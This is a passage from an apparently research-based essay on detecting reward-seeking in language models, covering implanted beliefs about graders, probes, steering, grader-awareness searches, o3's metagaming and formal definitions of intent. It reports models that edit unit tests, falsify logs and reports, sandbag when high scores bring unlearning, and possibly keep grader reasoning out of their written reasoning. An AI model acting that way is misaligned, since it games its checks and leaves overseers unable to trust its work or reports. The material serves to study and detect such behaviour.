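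The gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one in a second task, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. In one transcript of the promise task, the late checkpoint recalls that leadership treats broken commitments as a serious failure, reasons that the grader runs tests which would otherwise fail, and breaks its promise. Its reasoning here did include both preferences, but the team picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often that happened.

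### Two models that had learned to cheat

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two models that it had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. One started as gpt-oss-120b and the other as Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The reward depended on passing unit tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues hadn't trained either model, so these were a more independent check than the three authority-pleasing models.

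On short Python problems, the rate of comprehensions moved toward the grader's preference by the following amounts, averaged over the three rivals:

| Starting model | Before training that led to hacking | After it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The smaller increase for Kimi K2.5 is consistent with Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the training less. The other two style choices gave similar results on these problems, as did most of the other coding tasks. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on the promise task.

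The documents never mentioned test files, and a narrow habit of editing test files would not lead a model to write comprehensions because a grader favors them. Højmark and colleagues therefore take the increase as a sign that the models had learned a broad tendency to satisfy the grader. This is the most natural reading of the gpt-oss-120b result, and a weaker version of it fits the Kimi K2.5 result.

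It is less clear that learning to cheat caused the increase. Each hacker is compared with the model it started from, so the two differ in all of the reinforcement learning, not only in the hacking. The gap also grew during o3's capabilities training, which wasn't designed to teach cheating. A better comparison would train another copy of the starting model for equally long on the same coding tasks, but with tests it couldn't edit. If its gap grew just as much, training on test results would be enough to teach a model to follow graders, whether or not it learned to hack.

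### How far to trust an edited belief

All of these results come from fine-tuned copies, but the conclusions are about the original models, and fine-tuning can change more than the belief. After training on the documents, the three authority-pleasing models sided with their own authority in 37% to 46% of new conflicts, down from 67% to 72%. According to *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up post from the team, the two rounds of training shared one small set of added parameters, so training on the documents could partly overwrite the earlier training.

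A model can also learn something other than the intended fact. The same post describes a test of whether Kimi K2.5 would underperform on purpose if it was taught that scoring too highly on a benchmark would lead to *unlearning*, the deliberate removal of abilities. It sometimes did, but in some cases its reasoning showed that it believed the unlearning had already happened and that it was no longer smart enough to do well. A researcher who looked only at the scores would have mistaken these cases for a response to the threat.

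The team never broadly compared the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated prompts. In the post, they propose doing this with a large, varied set of prompts and using a language model to look for differences the implanted belief can't explain. Until someone does, comparing two fine-tuned copies is safer than comparing a fine-tuned copy with its original, because the two copies should share many side effects of fine-tuning.

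An implanted fact may also change some behaviors but not others. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as helpful to developers because it exposes faults in training environments. The training didn't prevent *emergent misalignment*, the broader misbehavior that can follow when a model learns to hack, although prompts with a similar message can partly prevent it. Belief edits of this kind may therefore be weaker than a model's answers to direct questions suggest.

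That makes it hard to interpret a gap of zero. Højmark and colleagues changed their recipe many times before it worked reliably. For instance, they stopped mixing ordinary web text into the training data because the models weren't recalling the implanted facts during tasks. On the promise task, Kimi K2.5 mentioned the implanted preferences about handling errors in only about 1% of its answers and almost never wrote the error-catching style, whatever the documents said. As with the prompt-based tests, a null result may show only that the model wasn't thinking about the information.

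Most rates in the study come from a single fine-tuned copy per condition. The team repeated one setting five times on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, and the final rates fell between 82% and 86%. The five sets of documents overlapped heavily and followed an older recipe, so the true variation is probably larger, but it would have to be far larger to explain a gap of 78 points. Variation between reinforcement-learning runs is a bigger concern, because the o3 trend comes from one run of one model and another run might not show it.

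A model might also notice that someone has edited its beliefs. The team searched about 80,000 answers for signs of this and found one clear case, in which a reward hacker wondered whether what it knew about the grader was a red herring. The search could only find doubts that a model wrote down. In a discussion under Højmark and colleagues' online summary, a team member said he expected that fake documents might stop working on more capable models, because their more coherent picture of the world would make false information stand out. He also thought developers could probably train current models to detect false facts.

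### Following a grader without exploiting it

Even a perfect version of this method wouldn't show that an exploit is targeted. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, that reward-seeking and reward hacking don't imply each other. A model can hack out of habit, without considering what the grader rewards, and a model that does consider it may never hack.

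Suppose a policy always gives whichever answer it expects its judge to score highest. If the judge is accurate, the policy states its answer flatly when it is probably right and hedges when it isn't, as the designers intended. The policy would have a large gap in the grader's favor even though the judge has no flaw to exploit. With the judge that over-rewards confidence, the same policy would bluff.

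A large gap also doesn't explain the exploits a policy has. A policy might follow the grader's preference for a style of quotation mark and still bluff out of habit, because different mechanisms can produce different behaviors. A policy could also search every test suite for bugs but ignore the grader's preference about quotation marks, in which case its gap on coding style would be close to zero.

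After the fine-tuning, the gpt-oss-120b hacker rarely used the exploit it had learned in training, but it still showed a large gap. It edited test files in 2% of runs on a task designed to tempt it, the same rate as the unmodified model after the same fine-tuning. Yet the fine-tuned copies followed the grader's preference about comprehensions by an average of 86 points. One test in the task contradicted another, so no honest solution could pass every test. The hacker still cheated to pass the impossible test, mainly by adding a special case for that one input, and passed it in 39% of runs, against 16% for the unmodified model.

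The promise experiment comes closer to testing an exploit. Documents in which the grader rewards completion and leadership demands honesty describe a grader with a flaw, and the late checkpoint did what that grader would reward. But the flaw was fictional, and the reversed documents changed both what leadership wanted and what the grader rewarded. To test whether a known exploit depends on a known flaw, an experimenter has to keep the designers' wishes the same and change only the policy's belief about the flaw.

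### An experiment on a single flaw

Suppose a policy bluffs, and retraining has shown that the judge's excessive credit for confidence shaped the bluffing. We would fine-tune two copies of the policy, each on one of two matched sets of documents. One set says the judge still over-scores confident wrong answers. The other says the developers have repaired this flaw and such answers now score nothing. Both sets discuss confidence equally often. They also state equally clearly that the developers want the model to hedge when it is unsure, so that the model can't take the repair as new information about what they want.

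We then ask both copies questions that the original policy usually gets wrong, without mentioning a judge. If h is the share of answers that bluff, the measure is

Δ_flaw = logit h(flaw exists) − logit h(flaw repaired)

Suppose the policies from the three-answer example treat the repaired judge as one that scores the correct answer highest. The policy with all its weight on sounding sure then has a gap of 0, the evenly split policy has a gap of about 3.4, and the policy with all its weight on predicting the judge has a gap of about 7.3. Real policies will recall the documents less reliably, which should shrink the gap.

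A positive gap could still have a dull explanation. Reading about a repaired judge may make a model more cautious in general. The experimenter can check this with a second exploit that depends on a different flaw, such as flattery that earns extra points from the same judge. Another pair of copies would learn that this second flaw still exists or that the developers have repaired it. The possible explanations then predict different results:

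| What controls the two exploits | After news that the confidence flaw is gone | After news that the flattery flaw is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Neither changes | Neither changes |
| General caution about a stricter judge | Both decrease | Both decrease |
| A separate belief about each flaw | Only bluffing decreases | Only flattery decreases |

The last row would be strong evidence that each exploit depends on what the policy believes about the specific flaw it targets. As with the prompt-based tests, the experiment should also be run on the model from before reinforcement learning, to show whether training on the flawed judge created this dependence.

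For a coding model, it would be better for the documents to describe a grader that ignores edited test files and runs the original tests than to describe test files that nobody can edit. If the files can't be edited, a model may stop trying because it expects to fail, whether it was editing them for the score or for some unrelated reason. With a grader that ignores the edits, editing is still possible but no longer raises the score, so a model that edits out of habit should continue, while a policy that edits for the score should stop and perhaps look for another exploit.

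The test also needs a model that still uses the exploit after fine-tuning. The gpt-oss-120b hacker's 2% rate of test-file editing is too low to fall much further. The Kimi K2.5 hacker is a better candidate because it still edited test files in 13% of runs after learning from documents about coding style, against 0% for its unmodified counterpart. Detecting a halving of that rate at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power would take about 320 runs per fine-tuned copy of the model. Each condition would also need several copies to account for variation in the fine-tuning.

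Højmark and colleagues didn't run this test. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has done the reverse, with a model that learned about reward-model biases from documents and exploits them. Testing an existing exploit would instead require documents saying that the flaw it relies on is absent.

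## Looking for an internal model of the evaluator

The belief experiments study a policy from the outside. If the policy's behavior changes, something inside it must have carried the information from the documents to the answer, but the experiments don't show what. Another approach is to look inside the policy for a state that already concerns the evaluator. This could reveal that a policy has worked out what its evaluator rewards without being told, even if it never mentions this in its answers.

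To have an internal model of the evaluator, a policy must have some internal state that carries information about what the evaluator rewards, and it must use that state to choose its outputs. A policy can meet the first condition without meeting the second, and researchers need different tools to test each one.

### Carrying information and using it

A language model processes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations. To look for information about a judge, they could collect the activations a from prompts that describe lenient and strict judges, then fit

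P(lenient) = σ(u · a + b)

where u is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe is accurate on new prompts, the activations carry information that separates the two kinds of judge.

But the policy may not use this information. With w_c = 4 and w_j = 0, the two-weight policy from the three-answer example still computes j, its prediction of which answer the judge will score highest, so a probe could read that answer from it with perfect accuracy. Yet j has no effect on the output, and the policy bluffs only because of w_c. Large language models compute many things about their input that don't matter for the task, so a successful probe is weak evidence that the model uses the information.

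*Steering* tests for use by changing the activations while the model runs. Researchers often find a direction v for a concept by comparing prompts that mention it with matched prompts that don't:

v = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

They then replace a with a − αv to suppress the concept, or with a + αv to strengthen it, where α sets the size of the change. In the two-weight policy, the equivalent is to overwrite j so that it marks the strict judge's favorite while the prompt still describes the lenient judge. Overwriting j makes no difference if all the weight is on sounding sure, but if all the weight is on predicting the judge, the policy almost stops bluffing.

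Steering results are harder to interpret in a real network, because a direction found in this way can represent more than the intended concept, and pushing activations away from their usual values can change behavior just by damaging the model. Experimenters therefore need to compare the result with the effect of steering along irrelevant directions.

A probe that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. In 2024, Wen and colleagues tried a kind of probe that can detect intended deception, for instance in models with a deliberately implanted backdoor. It didn't detect the misleading answers that training on human feedback had produced. The policies may have had no intention to deceive, which would fit incidental exploitation. Or they may have represented what they were doing differently from the models with backdoors, so that the probe missed it.

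The policies could have had a model of the evaluator even if they had no intention to deceive. A policy can represent the fact that raters like detailed evidence without representing its own answer as false. It might even have represented the wrong answer as true. The failed probe is therefore evidence against the kind of internal state found in deliberately deceptive models, but it doesn't show whether the policies represented their raters.

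### A model of the judge or a list of what it likes

Even if a probe succeeds and steering changes the answers, the state could still be a list of features that used to earn points rather than a model of the judge. Researchers who study animal minds have argued about a similar problem for decades. In experiments that Brian Hare and colleagues published in 2000, a low-ranking chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one and preferred the piece that its rival couldn't see. Perhaps it understood what its rival could see. The psychologists Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk objected that a rule about observable facts, such as avoiding food that a dominant animal is facing, would explain the results equally well.

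The objection applies very widely. A chimpanzee can't observe another's mind, so it could only reason about what the other sees by inferring it from cues such as the direction of the other's face. A second chimpanzee that responded directly to those cues, without making the inference, would behave identically. The philosopher Robert Lurz discusses this as the *logical problem*, and more experiments of the same design don't solve it.

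Povinelli and Vonk proposed a different design. A chimpanzee first tries on two visors that are easy to tell apart. It can see through only one of them, but nobody can tell which from the outside. It can then beg from two people, one wearing each visor. It has never watched anyone behave in these visors, so it has no rule about how people wearing them act. To choose the person who can see, it has to apply its own experience of seeing to someone else.

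A similar problem arises for a trained policy. It could have learned that confident wording and flattery both earn points, and it could use this list to choose its answers. If the list counted as a model of the judge, the criterion would be far too easy to meet. Even the three logits in the simplest example carry some information about what the judge rewards, since training with a different judge would have produced different logits. The criterion is useful only if it requires the policy's internal state to support correct choices in cases where a list of past successes doesn't help.

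The best candidate for such a case is a flaw that the policy never exploited for reward in training. Suppose a judge has ten flaws, and the policy can exploit only five of them in training. It learns about the other five in some other way, such as from documents that aren't scored. A policy with a list of rewarded features would keep exploiting the first five, while one that uses a model of the judge should also exploit the other five at the first opportunity.

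Two controls would make this test much more convincing. The held-out flaws have to differ from the rewarded ones, because a policy that learned to flatter might also agree with the user more often without knowing anything about the judge. The documents should also describe some *sham flaws*, which are just as easy to act on but which the documents attribute to a different evaluator. With h as the exploit rate again,

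transfer = (change in h for held-out flaws) − (change in h for sham flaws)

where each change runs from before the reward training to after it, and the policy has read the same documents both times. With invented numbers, if training raises the rate from 5% to 40% for held-out flaws and from 5% to 15% for sham flaws, the transfer is 25 percentage points. A second copy of the policy should get the two sets of flaws the other way round, in case one set is more tempting.

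The belief experiments on the two reward hackers come fairly close to this test. Højmark and colleagues invented the grader's preference for a style of code, so a list of what had earned reward couldn't have contained it.

A critic could still propose that the policy follows a rule such as "do whatever the text says the grader likes". But to follow this rule, the policy would have to identify the grader, learn an arbitrary fact about its preferences and apply that fact in a later task where nobody mentions it, so the rule is hardly an alternative to a model of the evaluator. Povinelli and Vonk's objection is strongest when the rule is much simpler than the mindreading it replaces, and weakens as the rule has to cover more unfamiliar cases.

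### Unspoken signs of a grader

Developers who look inside their own large models mostly ask the simpler question of whether the model is thinking about a grader at all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the report that accompanied the model's release, describes a search through episodes from the model's reinforcement learning for such thoughts that were present in the activations but absent from the text.

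The main tool was a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which compresses an activation into a short English description and tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Researchers can therefore read what the NLA has extracted from the activation. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes and took the activations at 50 random tokens that the model wrote. The NLA described each activation, and a classifier based on Claude judged whether the description reflected reasoning about a grader or a scoring rubric.

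In around 5% of the episodes, the search found signs of a grader even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. The signs appeared on ordinary code, unrelated reasoning and text meant for the user. A second classifier, which judged whether the model was adapting its behavior to game the grader, found this *exploitative* awareness in 0.5% of all sampled episodes, including some whose prompts did mention grading.

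These are rates of episodes in training, not rates of exploits, and Anthropic doesn't trust the method to give precise estimates. Sampling only 50 tokens can make the rate too low. If 1% of the tokens in an episode carry a sign of a grader, 50 random tokens miss all of them with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. But false alarms can make the rate too high. Suppose the NLA and the classifier together produce a false alarm on one token in a thousand, and one such token is enough to flag an episode. Then the share of episodes flagged by mistake is

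1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

which is about as large as the reported rate. Anthropic has some confidence from other early experiments that the signs aren't just hallucinations of the NLA. Even so, the 5% figure by itself isn't strong evidence that the model was thinking about graders in one episode out of twenty.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the card's alignment assessment, notes that the card's evaluators come largely from the same family of models, so they may agree only because they share the same assumptions. This search has a similar problem, because a Claude model interpreted descriptions of another Claude model's activations. The interpreting model may be too ready to read a vague phrase about checking or requirements as a reference to a grader.

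Individual cases can be more suggestive than the overall rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an expense-auditing task with no mention of a grader. An early version of the model noticed that one receipt fell under several overlapping rules, so adding up the charges would count the receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same tokens, the NLA produced "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care". The model's final answer gave the double-counted total without the note.

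These descriptions concern what a particular grader would tolerate, so they are closer to an internal model of the evaluator than the thought that a grader exists. They also fit what the model did. But the example came from a search through transcripts that behavioral monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and the model could have dropped the note for another reason, such as forgetting it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, warns that an NLA description on its own shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

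A model can also be aware of a grader without exploiting it. In a check of 850 transcripts from tests of Opus 5's dangerous capabilities, Anthropic found 16 in which the model discovered a way to get more points from a grader but decided against it, reasoning that this would be gaming the evaluation or would miss the point of the task. In these cases, the model evidently represented a flaw in its evaluator and used that representation to avoid the exploit.

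### Suppressing grader awareness

The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 goes further by combining the NLA with probes and steering. The researchers studied coding tasks from training, using a version of the model that differed from the released one in ways they considered important. They divided the tasks by how likely a policy was to gain reward by exploiting a language-model grader.

According to the NLA, awareness of a grader was more common in the high-risk tasks, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. A Claude model made the final judgment about each transcript after seeing a summary of the training task. The summary could have influenced that judgment, since exploitation seems more plausible when the task has an exploitable judge.

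The probes provide a check that doesn't rely on this judgment. The researchers took the activations at the end of the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and compared them with those for longer versions of the phrase, including one that added that a language-model judge would grade the code on its style. Each comparison gave a direction, and the researchers measured how closely activations from the transcripts lined up with it. Activations from the high-risk tasks lined up more closely than those from the low-risk tasks. Within the high-risk tasks, activations from transcripts flagged by the NLA method lined up more closely than the rest.

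The agreement between the two methods makes it less likely that the NLA is purely hallucinating. But it is only a correlation, and a direction that separates kinds of tasks may respond to other differences between them. Anthropic also tried to measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, but couldn't. The features may have been missing, or the researchers may not have recognized them. This is another case where a negative result from one tool is weak evidence that something is absent, since a researcher who had used only sparse autoencoders might have concluded that there was nothing to find.

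Awareness in the high-risk tasks increased over training. Nominal awareness, in which the model notes that a grader exists, rose more than exploitative awareness. A monitor searched only the written reasoning for references to guidelines or instructions that weren't in the task. It also found an increase, but it flagged far fewer episodes than the NLA did.

The researchers then used steering to test whether the awareness affected behavior. They built three directions, one for being graded in training and two for exploiting a language-model judge, and suppressed each at every layer. They kept the strength low enough that output quality hardly suffered. As a control, they used a direction from two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station.

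The researchers measured three habits in how the model presents its work to users: flagging minor decisions as judgment calls, advertising its own good conduct (which the card calls "virtue signaling") and declaring that it was following the user's instructions. Suppressing grader awareness made all three less common. It also lowered the part of the training reward that a model assigns for behavior, and suppressing the direction aimed most specifically at exploiting a judge lowered it most. The content of the solutions seemed to change much less, although the researchers didn't measure this.

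This is better evidence that the model uses these representations than any probe could provide, because the intervention changed both the behavior and the reward. The researchers conclude that representations of the grader cause some of these habits, and that the effects are mostly superficial. But one of the three directions came from a phrase about "using a style that explicitly exploits an LLM judge". Subtracting that direction might suppress the idea of a showy style directly, which would reduce the showy habits even if representations of the grader played no part. The sentences about trains don't control for this. A better control would be a phrase in which the assistant writes code in an elaborate style to suit its own taste.

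The direction for being graded in training doesn't mention style, so it avoids this problem. But a model may present its work more carefully whenever it expects someone to check it, without representing what that person wants, and the third criterion requires information about *what* the evaluator rewards. One could test for that information by building a direction from two judges, one who likes flagged judgment calls and one who dislikes them, and then checking whether steering along it can both strengthen and weaken the habit.

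The decline in reward doesn't settle the matter either. If graders reward a habit, anything that makes the habit less common will tend to lower the reward, whether or not it involves the grader. The decline is mainly evidence that training had favored these habits, which bears on the first criterion.

In a further experiment, the researchers rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use, with more realistic user messages and parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The three habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness, as measured by the NLA, declined only modestly. So the habits seem to depend partly on other features of the training prompts. The model may have learned simple rules, like the chimpanzee's, that link the look of a task directly to a way of presenting the work.

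Transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of the model showed little grader awareness. Anthropic notes that rewarded behavior may therefore fail to carry over from training to deployment. Grader awareness might also teach a model to exploit success criteria in general. The researchers suggest testing this by strengthening the awareness and looking for an increase in exploits, but they hadn't run that test.

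The earlier work on Opus 4.8 shows why the control directions matter. It suppressed a related concept, awareness of being *evaluated*, in 200 simulated scenarios. All three evaluation-awareness directions moderately increased misaligned behavior. The control directions also increased it, though by less, and one of them reduced written mentions of being tested about as much as the real directions did. The steering also measurably degraded the output. Part of the increase in misaligned behavior therefore came from disturbing the network at all. Without the controls, one could easily have attributed the whole increase to suppressed evaluation awareness and concluded that the model behaves well because it suspects a test.

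### Metagaming in o3

Written reasoning can also reveal a model of the evaluator. Although it is an output, it can serve as an internal state because a reasoning model reads what it has written so far and builds on it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied such reasoning for OpenAI in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task.

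In one of their examples, a model under pressure to falsify a log speculates about how its particular evaluator works. It guesses that the scoring may use a language model to judge how believable its answer is, or may look for certain keywords. In another example, the instructions forbid the model to use code for its calculations, and the model considers whether a monitor would notice if it did.

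Metagaming in this sense can involve mistaken beliefs about the evaluator. A model can rightly conclude that someone is testing it and still be wrong about which answer the test rewards. This matters for the third criterion because a mistaken picture of the evaluator can guide behavior without carrying any information about the real one. A policy with such a picture might aim at a flaw that doesn't exist while exploiting a real one by accident.

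Critics object that the concept is not clearly defined. A language model has to infer where a text came from and what its author wanted. Working out that the author was writing a test is part of understanding the text, and it isn't obvious why the author's intentions should count as outside the story. If the prompt openly describes an evaluation, it is even less clear which thoughts about the evaluation would count as outside the story.

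Defenders accept that the definition could be better but think some cases are clear, such as the model that worries about a monitor nobody has mentioned. This seems right, and these cases are evidence that the model thinks about how its output will be judged. But the broad definition still limits what the rates can show here, because "metagaming" covers thoughts about monitors, rewards, hidden tests and the purpose of a scenario, and only some of these concern what an evaluator rewards. A rise in the overall rate could come mostly from thoughts that don't concern this.

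Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming rose during part of o3's capabilities training, both on alignment tests and on hard engineering tasks. A narrower category, in which the model says that it may be in a test of its alignment, rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment tests and stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. Over the same period, the model hardly improved at telling real transcripts from tests when asked afterwards. It seems to have become more inclined to think about whether it is being tested without getting much better at recognizing tests.

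In the five alignment environments examined in more detail, the model reasoned more explicitly about reward over the course of training and searched more often for a grader it assumed existed. The searches are useful evidence because they show the model acting on that assumption. In the log scenario, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the increase wasn't just a result of the model writing more.

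The model also increasingly used words like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for oversight or feedback outside the story, which the researchers noticed only after a lot of manual reading. A monitor that searched for "grader" and "reward" would have missed many of these cases, and one that compared checkpoints might have mistaken the change in vocabulary for a change in how often the model thought about its evaluator.

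### When scoring well is costly

Comparing two versions of a prompt gives some idea of what triggers this reasoning. Both versions tell the model that it is being evaluated on a question-answering test. In the standard version, the model reads documents saying that a score *above* a threshold will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to underperform on purpose, or *sandbag*. In the other version, a score *below* the same threshold blocks deployment, so the model can simply do its best.

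Schoen and Nitishinskaya used many definitions to count the model's references to being evaluated. The references increased significantly over training, but only in the standard version. Both versions call the task an evaluation, so that word can't explain the difference. The model reasons more about the test when a high score has a bad consequence.

One explanation is that the model works out what the test is meant to measure when the obvious strategy is in doubt. That would be good evidence of an internal model of the evaluator, because the model would be reasoning about the evaluator selectively, when doing so could change its choice. But the standard version is also stranger, because it punishes good answers, and the model could respond to that by speculating about tests without using the speculation in its answer. A third version that is equally odd but leaves the best strategy obvious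 could separate these explanations. For example, scores ending in an odd digit could change the color of a report.

As the model reasoned more about how its environment scored it, its misaligned behavior didn't simply increase. In one scenario, the model could give a safety board false copies of its private survey answers. It reasoned about a growing range of possible rewards and kinds of oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up close to where it had started. Successful reward hacking also stayed very rare across all training environments during this period.

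### Better behavior or silence

Comparing the late checkpoint from capabilities training with the released o3 shows what changed afterwards, when the model also went through safety training. On a software task that is impossible to complete, metagaming barely declined, from 62.1% to 58.3%. Two other environments moved in opposite directions:

| Environment | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
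|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering with a reason to sandbag | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

In the log scenario, the model almost stopped falsifying the log and writing about graders. It may have learned to be honest for good reasons, and so no longer needed to think about who was watching. Or it may have behaved well because it still expected a grader to punish falsification, but learned to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning. The written record is the same in both cases, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are working on a way to distinguish them.

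A third possibility is that the model learned a reflex against falsifying records that involves no reasoning about honesty or graders. This would also produce good behavior and silence, but the reflex might not extend to kinds of records that never came up in training.

The late checkpoint still put many of these thoughts into words, so researchers could train a probe to recognize the activations that accompany written metagaming there, then apply it to the released model in the log scenario. If the probe responded strongly even though the text never mentioned a grader, the model would probably be metagaming silently. If it didn't respond, later training might have removed the thoughts or only changed how the network represents them.

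Steering could then show whether any unverbalized thoughts still affected behavior. If the model falsified logs again when those thoughts were suppressed, its good behavior would seem to depend on expecting a grader. So far, steering hasn't given a clear answer for o3. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya steered the late checkpoint and the released model along a direction meant to separate evaluation from deployment, the effects differed from test to test. On some tests, misaligned actions disappeared whether they strengthened the direction or suppressed it. They take this as a sign that the difference between evaluation and deployment isn't the relevant concept for this model. A direction built from what the model expects its grader to reward might work better, and it would match the third criterion more closely.

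## Testing whether the exploit is chosen as a means to a high score

Researchers who find an internal model of the evaluator still have to show why the policy produces a particular exploit. Claude Opus 5, for example, sometimes used what it knew about a grader to avoid an exploit. By the fourth criterion, an exploit is targeted if the policy produces it because it leads to a high score, and would drop the exploit if it were sure of getting that score without it.

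### Which outcomes an agent intends

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, distinguish intending an action from intending an outcome. Roughly, someone intends an outcome of his action if he wouldn't have acted that way had it made no difference to that outcome. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is having lunch with Sibella. Louis intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella, because he wouldn't have planted the bomb if it made no difference to Rufus, but would have planted it even if it made no difference to Sibella.

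This rough version fails if Louis wants them both dead. If the bomb made no difference to one of them, he would still plant it to kill the other, so it would follow that he intends neither death. The full definition therefore looks for a smallest set of outcomes that together explain the choice. Let EU(a) be the expected utility of action a. An agent that does a intends to affect the outcomes O if they belong to a set O′ for which

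EU(a) ≤ max over a′ of EU(a′, with O′ fixed as a would have left it)

and no smaller part of O′ satisfies the same inequality. The alternatives a′ come from a *reference set*, which the person applying the definition has to choose.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, adapt this to machine-learning systems. On their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action when some other action would be just as good if it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car, he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Similarly, a policy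 might bluff as a means to the score even if misleading the user is only a side effect.

Their definition also corrects a problem with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition of intending a particular outcome. Suppose a recommendation algorithm earns reward while a user watches, and the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. Sleep is the best outcome for the algorithm, so the earlier definition implies that it intends the user to "watch" only when he is asleep, even though it can't put anyone to sleep. Under the newer definition, it intends only the watching it can influence.

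Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, use a looser notion of intent and distinguish it from an *incentive*. An incentive exists if a behavior increases reward in training, so the judge that over-rewards confidence gives every policy an incentive to bluff, including policies that never do. A system has intent if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behavior affects some objective. They contrast this with incidental behavior, such as behavior that occurs by chance. But that contrast leaves out reflexes, which are systematic but involve no planning. They report that researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. One approach they consider promising is to change the system's situation and see whether it adapts, as Ward and colleagues do.

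### A coding agent with a guaranteed pass

Suppose a coding agent values passing its tests at 10 points. Honest work passes half the time, with 1 point deducted for effort. Editing the tests passes 95% of the time, with 2 points deducted.

| | Value of honest work | Value of editing the tests |
|---|---|---|
| The pass depends on what the agent does | 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 | 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5 |
| The pass is guaranteed | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

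The agent edits the tests in the first case and works honestly in the second, so its editing was a means to the pass. A reflex would edit the tests in both cases. (The formal definition uses a slightly weaker guarantee, under which honest work passes whenever editing would have passed. Honest work is then worth 8.5, which is still more than the 7.5 that editing earns, so the verdict is the same.)

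However, the result depends on how much effort each option takes. Editing a test is often easier than solving the problem. If the effort of editing subtracts only 0.5 points, then when a pass is guaranteed, editing is worth 9.5 and honest work is worth 9. If these were the only options, an agent that cares only about passing and its own effort would keep editing, and this would look like a reflex. The experiment therefore has to let the agent hand in the code unchanged, which is its best option, worth 10, because it passes without any effort.

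This is why Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the reference set explicit. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative was not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If it was another job with the same pay, he intends only to impress her.

An agent can also have several reasons to exploit, like Louis with his two victims. Suppose that a passing test run also pleases the user, which the agent values at 3 points, and that editing again subtracts 2 points. If only the grader's pass is guaranteed, editing is worth 10 + 0.95 × 3 − 2 = 10.85 and honest work is worth 10 + 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 10.5, so the agent keeps editing. If both outcomes are guaranteed, honest work is worth 12 and editing 11, so the agent works honestly. An agent that still exploits when its score is guaranteed may therefore have been exploiting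 partly to get the score.

### Guaranteeing outcomes to real systems

Ward and colleagues first apply their definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When experimenters later put it directly in front of the agent, the agent still went to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behavior, even though training had rewarded getting it. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was right in front of it, so by the definition it had intended to get the coin.

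They then tried the idea on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, by adding sentences to prompts. In one conversation, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user's question already suggested a banana, it agreed. If the question suggested an apple instead, it kept hinting at bananas. The apple case is a control, which shows that GPT-4 wasn't just reacting to any mention of fruit.

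Another case shows how this kind of test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it, naming the explosive in English. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive, because it stopped when that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have identified what the text was about until the user named the explosive, in which case it never intended to teach him. They also suggest that the added sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless, in which case the definition could be right about GPT-4's intent. In both explanations, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive.

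These are demonstrations with single conversations, and none involves a flawed evaluator. Højmark and colleagues studied graders, but they changed what the grader rewarded and never guaranteed the score. Neither study tested whether a policy stops using a known exploit when its score is guaranteed.

### An assured-score test for an exploit

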